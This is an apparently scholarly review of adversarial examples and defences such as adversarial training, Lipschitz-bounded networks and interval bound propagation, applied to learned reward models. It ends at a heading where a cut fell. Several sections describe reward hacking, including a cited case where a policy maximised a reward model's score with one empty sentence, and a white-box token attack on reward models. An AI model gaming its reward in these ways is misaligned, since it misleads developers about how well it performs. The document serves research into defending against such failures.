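# Adversarial training, architecture and uncertainty estimation as defences against adversarial counterexamples in neural networks

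## Why a learned reward needs to resist adversarial inputs

An adversarial counterexample, which most researchers call an "adversarial example", is an input that a person or a search program has picked to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An attacker alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier labels it wrongly, often with high confidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces counterexamples against spam filters back to 2004 and dates an effective method of finding them in neural networks to 2013.

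Counterexamples matter for security, but they also matter when a neural network supplies the reward for training another system. Training pushes that system towards whatever the network scores highly, including anything bad that it scores highly. This can happen without an attacker and is one form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Researchers have proposed defences that include adversarial training, choices about the network's architecture, and estimates of the network's own uncertainty.

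### Counterexamples and threat models

"Wrong output" is too vague to test, because an attacker who may change anything can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and no classifier should still answer "dog". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, which changes the attacker may make to the input, and what the attacker knows about the model. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

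For images, the attacker must usually keep some distance D(x, x′) between the original input x and the altered input x′ within a small number ε. Under the maximum norm, that distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.05 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.05. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. Either way, the assumption is that a change this small cannot alter the right answer. A size limit suits images better than some other data. The writer of a malicious program, for example, can rewrite it entirely as long as it still does its damage.

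A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute which way to push each input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and there are many cases in between. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works, and should use adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence.

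Once the threat model is fixed, a classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its clean accuracy was 98.4%. When they shifted the pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read, robust accuracy was 1%. Testers can rarely compute the worst allowed change exactly, so they report accuracy under the worst change an attack found, and a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

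### Why search finds what chance does not

Harmless-looking changes to a model's inputs can add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can shift each input by at most 0.05. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score, so all 1,000 shifts add 5.

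If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, each shift still moves the score by 0.005, but the shifts mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √1000 × 0.005 ≈ 0.16 from zero. Suppose the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of −2 means 12%. Adding 5, the total when all the shifts push the same way, raises the probability to 95%, while adding 0.16 raises it to about 14%.

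In general, with n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε, the worst-case movement is εmn, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, while random movement grows only with the square root of n. The more inputs a model has, the less we can learn about the worst case from random tests. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A search guided by some signal may find one quickly.

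### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A program can check the result of a sum or run a piece of code against tests, but there is no such check for helpfulness or tone. For these qualities, developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and use its output as the reward. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that automatically checkable rewards complement learned ones without replacing them.

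Its training data consist of pairs. A person, or sometimes another AI model, reads a prompt x and two answers and marks the better one. Write y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring y₊ is

σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)). Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero.

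Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing its output layer with a single linear layer, which multiplies each of the model's internal features by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. The last step of a reward model is therefore a longer version of the linear score above, except that someone who wants a high score cannot set the features one by one and has to find a text that produces them.

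On ordinary data, these models can agree with human labellers about as often as the labellers agree with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that its larger reward model agreed with labellers about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between labellers.

### How training turns into an attack

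In a typical set-up, the policy (the system being trained) writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats.

Suppose the score of an answer is its true worth plus an error. A procedure that favours high scores will then favour upward errors as much as true worth. Imagine that a reward model wildly overrates one answer in 10,000 and gets everything else right. A test on 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including an overrated one, so the model will probably look perfect. But if training draws 100,000 answers, it will almost certainly include several overrated ones, and they will have the highest scores in the batch. The algorithm then makes answers like them more common in the next batch, without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues make the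 general point that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training data and still be badly wrong about the answers the policy ends up giving after optimisation, because these drift away from the answers that people compared.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred.

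In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its only reward came from a reward model that scores each step of a solution. With a reward model from Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. With one from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within a hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had settled on a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no wrong step for the reward model to penalise. The problems were very hard for a language model of that size, so it had little room to improve by solving them correctly, and a stronger one might have done better.

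In the same study, Tiwari and colleagues also ran a white-box attack, searching for 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the score of incorrect solutions. The attack raised the Skywork model's average from 0.24 to 0.95, whereas the Qwen model's average fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The order was the opposite under ordinary training, which defeated the Qwen model completely. A likely reason is that the threat models differed. The attack could only insert text into an existing solution, but the policy could omit the solution altogether.

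This mismatch affects how lessons from image classifiers apply to reward models. A policy is a black-box attacker because it has access only to the scores, but it can collect a great many of them, and its answers don't have to stay within a small distance of a good one. Reward models still have this problem. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one, and found severe failures in particular categories.

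### The KL penalty

Developers do have a standard brake, which is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The full reward for an answer becomes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the price. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and hence the name KL penalty. An answer that the policy writes 100 times as often as the starting model did costs 4.6β. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the charge: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

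Liu and colleagues give a formula for the policy that does best under the penalised reward, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 5, the same amount as in the linear example, and that β is 1. The answer's probability relative to that of a correctly scored answer of equal worth then rises by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. This hardly matters if the starting model would have written the overrated answer once in a billion attempts. But if it would have written it once in a hundred, and the other answers all deserve and receive equal scores, the policy will write it about 60% of the time. Halving β raises the factor from 148 to about 22,000.

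The penalty should therefore protect quite well against strange strings of text, but poorly against faults that already appear occasionally in the starting model's output. Excess length is plausibly one such fault. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy could exploit such a bias towards longer summaries without straying far from ordinary writing.

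It is also unclear whether the penalty provides any benefit that stopping training early would not. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, but warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

### What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed

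*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) connected counterexamples with reward hacking several years before most of these experiments. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might therefore close its eyes. The paper lists "abstract rewards" among six causes of reward hacking, because a designer may need a neural network to recognise a concept such as cleanliness, and neural networks have counterexamples. It adds that a learned reward over many dimensions may be open to hacking if it is "pathologically high" along even one of them. It describes the learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is static and cannot respond.

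Amodei and colleagues briefly discuss "counterexample resistance" as one of their ten suggested approaches to reward hacking. They say that designers worried about learned components can draw on existing research into resisting counterexamples, such as adversarial training, and that "architectural decisions and weight uncertainty" may also help. They cite one paper for adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues, one for weight uncertainty, and none for architecture. Because counterexamples are just one manifestation of reward hacking, they caution that resistance to them "can only address a subset of these potential problems". It would not help with the robot that closes its eyes, because even a flawless mess detector will find no mess in a black image.

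Adversarial training means searching for counterexamples to the current model and training the model on them with the correct answers. Architectural choices change the network's structure, such as its layers or the functions inside them, so that changes to the input affect the output less. Weight uncertainty replaces each weight's single value with a probability distribution, in the hope that unfamiliar inputs will produce a visible spread of outputs, which a designer can treat as a warning.

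In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had a network that misclassified 89.4% of the counterexamples from a quick one-step attack. Training on such counterexamples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, much as the coin-tossing calculation would suggest. When the adversarially trained network did fail, however, its average confidence was still 81.4%, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch by their uncertainty. More than a decade later, Vassilev and colleagues still name adversarial training among the most promising defences, though they warn that it reduces accuracy. Their short list also includes methods that certify or formally verify a model's output, but not weight uncertainty or architecture as such.

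The evidence on all three defences is uneven. Theory and proofs address why counterexamples exist and how much an allowed change to the input can alter the output of certain networks. For image classifiers, there are benchmarks and a long record of attackers re-testing defences, mostly with only small changes to the image allowed. Game-playing agents face opponents who may make any legal move, which is closer to the freedom a policy has. Experiments on reward models bear directly on learned rewards, and observations of real systems give some idea of how much reward hacking involves counterexamples.

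## Theories of why counterexamples exist

Researchers have not agreed on why neural networks have counterexamples, and the main explanations imply different defences. If networks fail because they are too linear, a different architecture might fix them. If they fail because they rely on fragile patterns that help predict the labels, a defence has to change what they learn, and an ensemble (several networks trained for the same task) may share the weakness of its members. Other explanations imply that networks need more data or more weights.

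### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed counterexamples to linearity. In a linear model, many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the weighted sum. This reasoning holds exactly only for linear models, but they argued that neural networks behave in much the same way because designers prefer nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They were still hopeful about adversarial training because a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle keep its output constant around each training example and change it in between.

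One test of this idea used a radial basis function (RBF) network, a less linear architecture that is confident only near points it has learned. Under the one-step attack on handwritten digits, it got 55.4% of the inputs wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a more conventional network. A shallow RBF network is a weak classifier, however, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models of a similar kind, every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

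The linearity argument also implies that averaging several networks should not help much, since networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of counterexamples made to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made to fool only one. A counterexample transfers if it also works on networks other than the one it was made for.

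Two findings are hard to reconcile with the argument that linearity causes counterexamples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that the path from an image to its counterexample crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore less linear along the path where the argument assumes it is linear. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) cites earlier work in which adversarial training made networks more linear, which would be surprising if linearity were the cause. Neither finding rules out the weaker claim that many small contributions add up, because this requires only that they keep pushing in roughly the same direction. But the weaker claim does not explain why training would produce a network that relies on so many small contributions.

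### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, propose that networks rely on weakly predictive features because doing so is the best way to be accurate. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are also 1,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1.

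A single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. But the average of all 1,000 has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032, so its mean is more than six standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average has the wrong sign less than once in a billion times, so a classifier trained for accuracy will use it and mostly ignore x₁.

An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.4 can push every weak feature against the label, changing its mean from 0.2y to −0.2y. Their average then predicts the wrong label as often as it previously predicted the right one. The strong feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.4 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

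Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid this problem. After the attack, a typical input has a strong feature that points to the true label and weak features that point to the other label. An unaltered input from the opposite class looks the same when its strong feature is wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, so it misclassifies these lookalikes at the same rate as it correctly classifies the attacked inputs. The lookalikes are 5% of the clean data, while the inputs they resemble are 95% of the attacked data. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

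This bound holds for any classifier, however large, and any amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, in this model, a standard way of training a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. In the same model, adversarial training, which trains that classifier against the worst allowed shift, gives 95% on both by making it ignore useful evidence.

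A shift of 0.4 is not small compared with a strong feature of size 1, but the shift needed gets smaller as the number of weak features grows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With that many weak features, a mean of 0.008 is enough for over 99% clean accuracy, and a shift of 0.016 reverses the mean's sign.

It is less clear how far real images resemble this model. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that smaller changes tended to fool the more accurate ones. But Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially for handwritten digits. In some very similar artificial problems, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier also exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. Accuracy and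 robustness therefore conflict in some tasks, which can be identified only by measurement.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) turned the same idea into a general account of counterexamples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)], its average agreement with the label, is positive. It is robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)], the average when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input, is also positive. In the model above, the strong feature's agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.5 under attack, so it is robust, while a weak feature's falls from 0.2 to −0.2, so it is useful but non-robust.

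To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on counterexamples whose labels looked wrong to a person. They chose a target category for each training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in the target category, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

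If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful. Instead, it got 63.3% of the test pictures right when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Some of that accuracy could come from traces of visible features that the alterations added, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a reply. A stricter version avoids this problem by giving every picture from one category the same wrong target. Learning to classify by visible content would then lower the test score, but the new classifier still got 43.7% of the test pictures right.

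This result is strong evidence that at least some counterexamples exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures. Such patterns also explain transfer, since separately trained networks will find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation on five architectures and found that those which learned more from the mislabelled pictures were more vulnerable to counterexamples made for the original network.

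A reward model's training data could easily contain features of this sort, and a bias towards length may come from one. If the longer answer really was better in most of the comparisons, a reward model that uses length has learned something true about its data, and more accurate training on the same data would not remove the bias.

Replies to this account have mostly limited its scope. Preetum Nakkiran constructed counterexamples that do not transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted that non-robust features need not be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether these features are useful in general or are just shortcuts for networks that learn from labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reported that non-robust features can mislead ordinary classifiers even on unaltered photographs, including some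 that robust classifiers get right. But *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found them throughout medical images, so they do not seem to be peculiar to everyday photographs.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how many counterexamples use features of the data and how many exploit blind spots of a single network. The researchers made counterexamples for one network and tested them on four others that differed only in their random starting points. If the counterexample also changed the output of the other four, it probably used a feature of the data. If it did not, they called it an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one network. Very small changes to the input often produced bugs, while larger ones mostly used features. Bugs were also fragile. When the researchers applied the flips, crops and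 small rotations used in training to counterexamples built not to transfer, about 86% returned to the correct label, whereas about 95% of ordinary counterexamples kept the wrong one.

Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on another result from Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 study. That study built a "robust" set of pictures, meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. In the replication, such a classifier had 2.0% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Filtering the data once apparently gives much less robustness than searching for counterexamples throughout training.

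### Superposition

A more recent explanation is based on how networks represent concepts. Researchers who study this often treat each concept as a direction in the space of a layer's internal values. A layer with 500 values has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more concepts if their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it works because any one input contains only a few concepts, so they rarely interfere with one another.

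Suppose a concept's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 200 others. If three of those others are present at strength 1, they add 0.3 to the first concept's reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings that low. An attacker who activates all 200 at strength 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2. As in the earlier sum, many small contributions add up, but here they come from concepts inside the network, and the total depends on how the network has arranged those concepts.

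Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 internal values and then reconstruct them. The networks packed in more features when the features were made rarer, and vulnerability rose with the packing, except for a dip when features settled into pairs of opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

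Gorton and Lewis could not directly adjust superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's values into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed these values more accurately for adversarially trained versions of the network than for standard ones, which suggests that adversarially trained versions have less overlap between features. Images altered by a strong attack also activated about 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition causes the vulnerability of a real network. If it does, robustness reduces capacity, because a network that stops overlapping its concepts can hold fewer of them.

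Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived more specific predictions from the theory. In small networks with known features, they calculated the best direction of attack from the overlaps alone. The attacks that a search program found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with that direction, where 1 is a perfect match. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the features were uncorrelated and each network could arrange them in its own way. When the internal layer was wide enough to keep all the classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no counterexample.

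### How much data and how many weights robustness needs

The remaining theories concern what it takes to learn a robust classifier when one exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centres, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). Even so, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner can use that example (with its sign flipped if it comes from the −θ class) as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but on a new input the noise largely cancels, while the small true part adds up over all d coordinates.

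An attacker can prevent the cancellation by shifting each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, including their noise, or roughly ε·d·d^(1/4), while the true signal contributes only about d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the signal exceeds the attacker's shift once n exceeds roughly ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer examples than this, up to a logarithmic factor, the robust accuracy of any learning method is close to 50%, the same as guessing.

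They also give a case in which architecture removes most of the problem. If every input value is either −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 needs only one example. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why defences have done so well on them. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training pictures almost perfectly even under attack but classified only 47% of new pictures correctly under attack, as one would expect if it had too little training data. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that more data can widen the gap between robust and standard models.

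*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) examines how many weights a network needs to be robust. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it, so a small L means a smooth function. Fitting n training examples generally takes about n weights. According to the paper's law, a model with p weights that fits n examples in d dimensions must have an L of at least about √(nd/p). With n weights, L is at least about √d, and reducing it to about 1 takes nd weights, d times as many.

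The reasoning starts from a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, so it can hardly be near +1 on half of them and near −1 on the rest. The chance that it matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent very roughly e^p functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

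The proof makes three assumptions. The model's output must vary smoothly with its weights, and the weights must not be astronomically large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions stay close to their average, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern. A developer can avoid meeting the last condition by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. This could matter for reward models, whose labels are very noisy.

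Bubeck and Sellke compared their law of robustness with published results on 60,000 handwritten digits, in what they call a highly speculative exercise. They guessed that the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, and estimated that a robust network would need 10⁶ to 10⁷ weights. In the published experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same method gave an estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

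Bubeck and Sellke's result depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and concludes that a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. The bound on L that holds for every distribution is only of order n^(1/d), which is about 1.01 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so it hardly restricts L. Bubeck and Sellke also left open how smoothness on the training data relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for general distributions, and its overall bound is again of order n^(1/d).

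### Which evidence separates the theories

Either non-robust features or superposition alone can produce counterexamples, so the dispute is about how much each contributes in practice. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, and adding capacity to the network cannot remove it. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, counterexamples appeared when the layer was too narrow and vanished when it was wide enough. Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had 2 values to represent ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 values, the correlation was 0.16. Overlap at the output therefore explains little when the layer is wide enough, although earlier layers may have overlaps of their own.

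Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that the two accounts describe the same process, in which adversarial training removes non-robust features and so leaves fewer features to represent in superposition. In a toy network with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This is suggestive, but the weak features could hardly have survived in this experiment, because they never exceeded 0.2 while the attack could move the input by roughly 1.

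The most useful difference between the theories is whether they predict that networks will disagree on a counterexample, since many uncertainty estimates rely on such disagreement. Networks should disagree when the counterexample exploits a blind spot peculiar to one of them, but not when it exploits a feature they have all learned. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that blind spots matter mainly when the attacker can make only tiny changes. A policy trained against a reward model has no such limit, so I expect the errors it finds to be mostly ones that other networks share.

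The theories also have different implications for scale. Superposition and the law of robustness both suggest using larger networks, while Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests using more data. Neither would help where accuracy and robustness conflict, because any robust classifier must then give up some accuracy. A reward model in that position would have to match human labels somewhat less closely in order to ignore cues that a policy can fake.

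Most of these theories assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and stays close to it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) considers the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which is closer to the situation of a policy searching for high scores anywhere. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of a class vary in about 10 to 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat, and most of the images it would classify this way look like noise to a person.

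Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust network had about 250. Part of the fall may be because robust networks are less confident in general. Salvatore and colleagues counted only inputs that a network classified with at least 90% confidence, and robust networks typically have 60–70% confidence even in pictures they classify correctly.

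## Networks with proven limits on how far an input change can move the output

A counterexample can exist even when a strong attack fails to find it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. A strong attack that took 200 steps from each of ten starting points could not fool the network, but an exhaustive search of the same allowed changes found a change that made the network read the eight as a two.

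A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

For the most common kind of network, deciding exactly whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so exact methods become too slow as networks grow. Faster methods calculate a cautious bound, so an input they fail to certify may still be safe. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, also stress that a certificate proves that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate proves that it gives the same wrong answer for every nearby input.

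### Lipschitz-bounded architectures

One way to get a certificate is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of input change, is known in advance. Let M be the gap between the scores of the top two classes. To close this gap with the smallest possible change in the scores, an attacker lowers one and raises the other by M/2 each, which is a Euclidean distance of M/√2. An input change of size d moves the scores by at most L·d, so the answer is safe for any change smaller than

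M / (√2 · L).

If L is 1 and the top two scores are 1.5 and 1.0, the safe radius is 0.5/1.41 ≈ 0.35. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this is about 90/255.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is usually far too high to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the product is 1,024, and the same gap of 0.5 guarantees a radius of only 0.0003. A large gap doesn't help if L is also large. For one CIFAR-10 picture, Brau and colleagues report that an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to close it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same picture.

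Designers therefore try to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which add a penalty to training that is zero only when a layer's weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I. Such a matrix, called orthogonal, rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. The penalty only brings the weights close to this condition, so it does not guarantee a constant of 1. Many later designs calculate W from freely adjustable numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, but this takes extra computation.

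In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead move the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another during training. Their network combines information from neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting some of its internal values one position sideways, up or down. Between these steps it takes absolute values. Neither operation can enlarge the difference between two inputs. The design needs little enough computation to be trained with two billion weights.

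A Lipschitz constant of 1 is still not enough, because the gaps between the network's scores can be tiny. Training must also reward large gaps, for example by penalizing the network whenever the gap M is below √2·ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants. Training for a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy.

The proofs also require the code that calculates them to be correct. A common method of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable errors in one certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but more digits had counterexamples within that radius than this figure allowed.

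### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation follows the allowed changes through the network one layer at a time. It gives each internal value a lower and an upper limit, and calculates the limits for the next layer from these. Suppose a small network has two inputs and two hidden values:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The network outputs "yes" if its score, h₁ + h₂ − 0.9, is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the hidden values are 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the output is "yes".

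If an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Their sum is between 0.90 and 1.10, and their difference is between 0.10 and 0.30. The score is therefore at least 0.90 + 0.10 − 0.9 = 0.10. This is positive, which proves that no allowed change turns the answer into "no".

With a limit of 0.1 on the input change, the method cannot certify the answer. The lower bounds of h₁ and h₂ fall to 0.8 and 0, which gives a score of −0.1. No input within the limit has this score, because the attacker must lower x₂ to minimise h₁ but raise it to minimise h₂. Interval bounds miss this conflict because they are computed separately for each hidden value. The true minimum score is 0.1, and the answer is safe for any limit below 0.15, twice the 0.075 that the intervals can certify.

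In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues nevertheless found that networks can learn weights that keep the bounds fairly tight. Calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so they could do it in every training step. They trained on a mixture of the ordinary scores and a worst case that combines the lower limit for the right class with the upper limits for the others, and gradually increased the allowed change from zero. For changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel value, this training method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 22% to 32%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper, describes interval bounds as the core of all the recent leading methods for certified training.

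Interval bounds can also cover changes to text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies them to document classifiers when the attacker may replace words with synonyms. Interval bounds certified 46% and 51% accuracy for two classifiers trained with them, while CROWN-IBP, a more elaborate method, certified only 9% for each. This fits the finding that networks adapt to the bound used in their training.

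### Randomized smoothing

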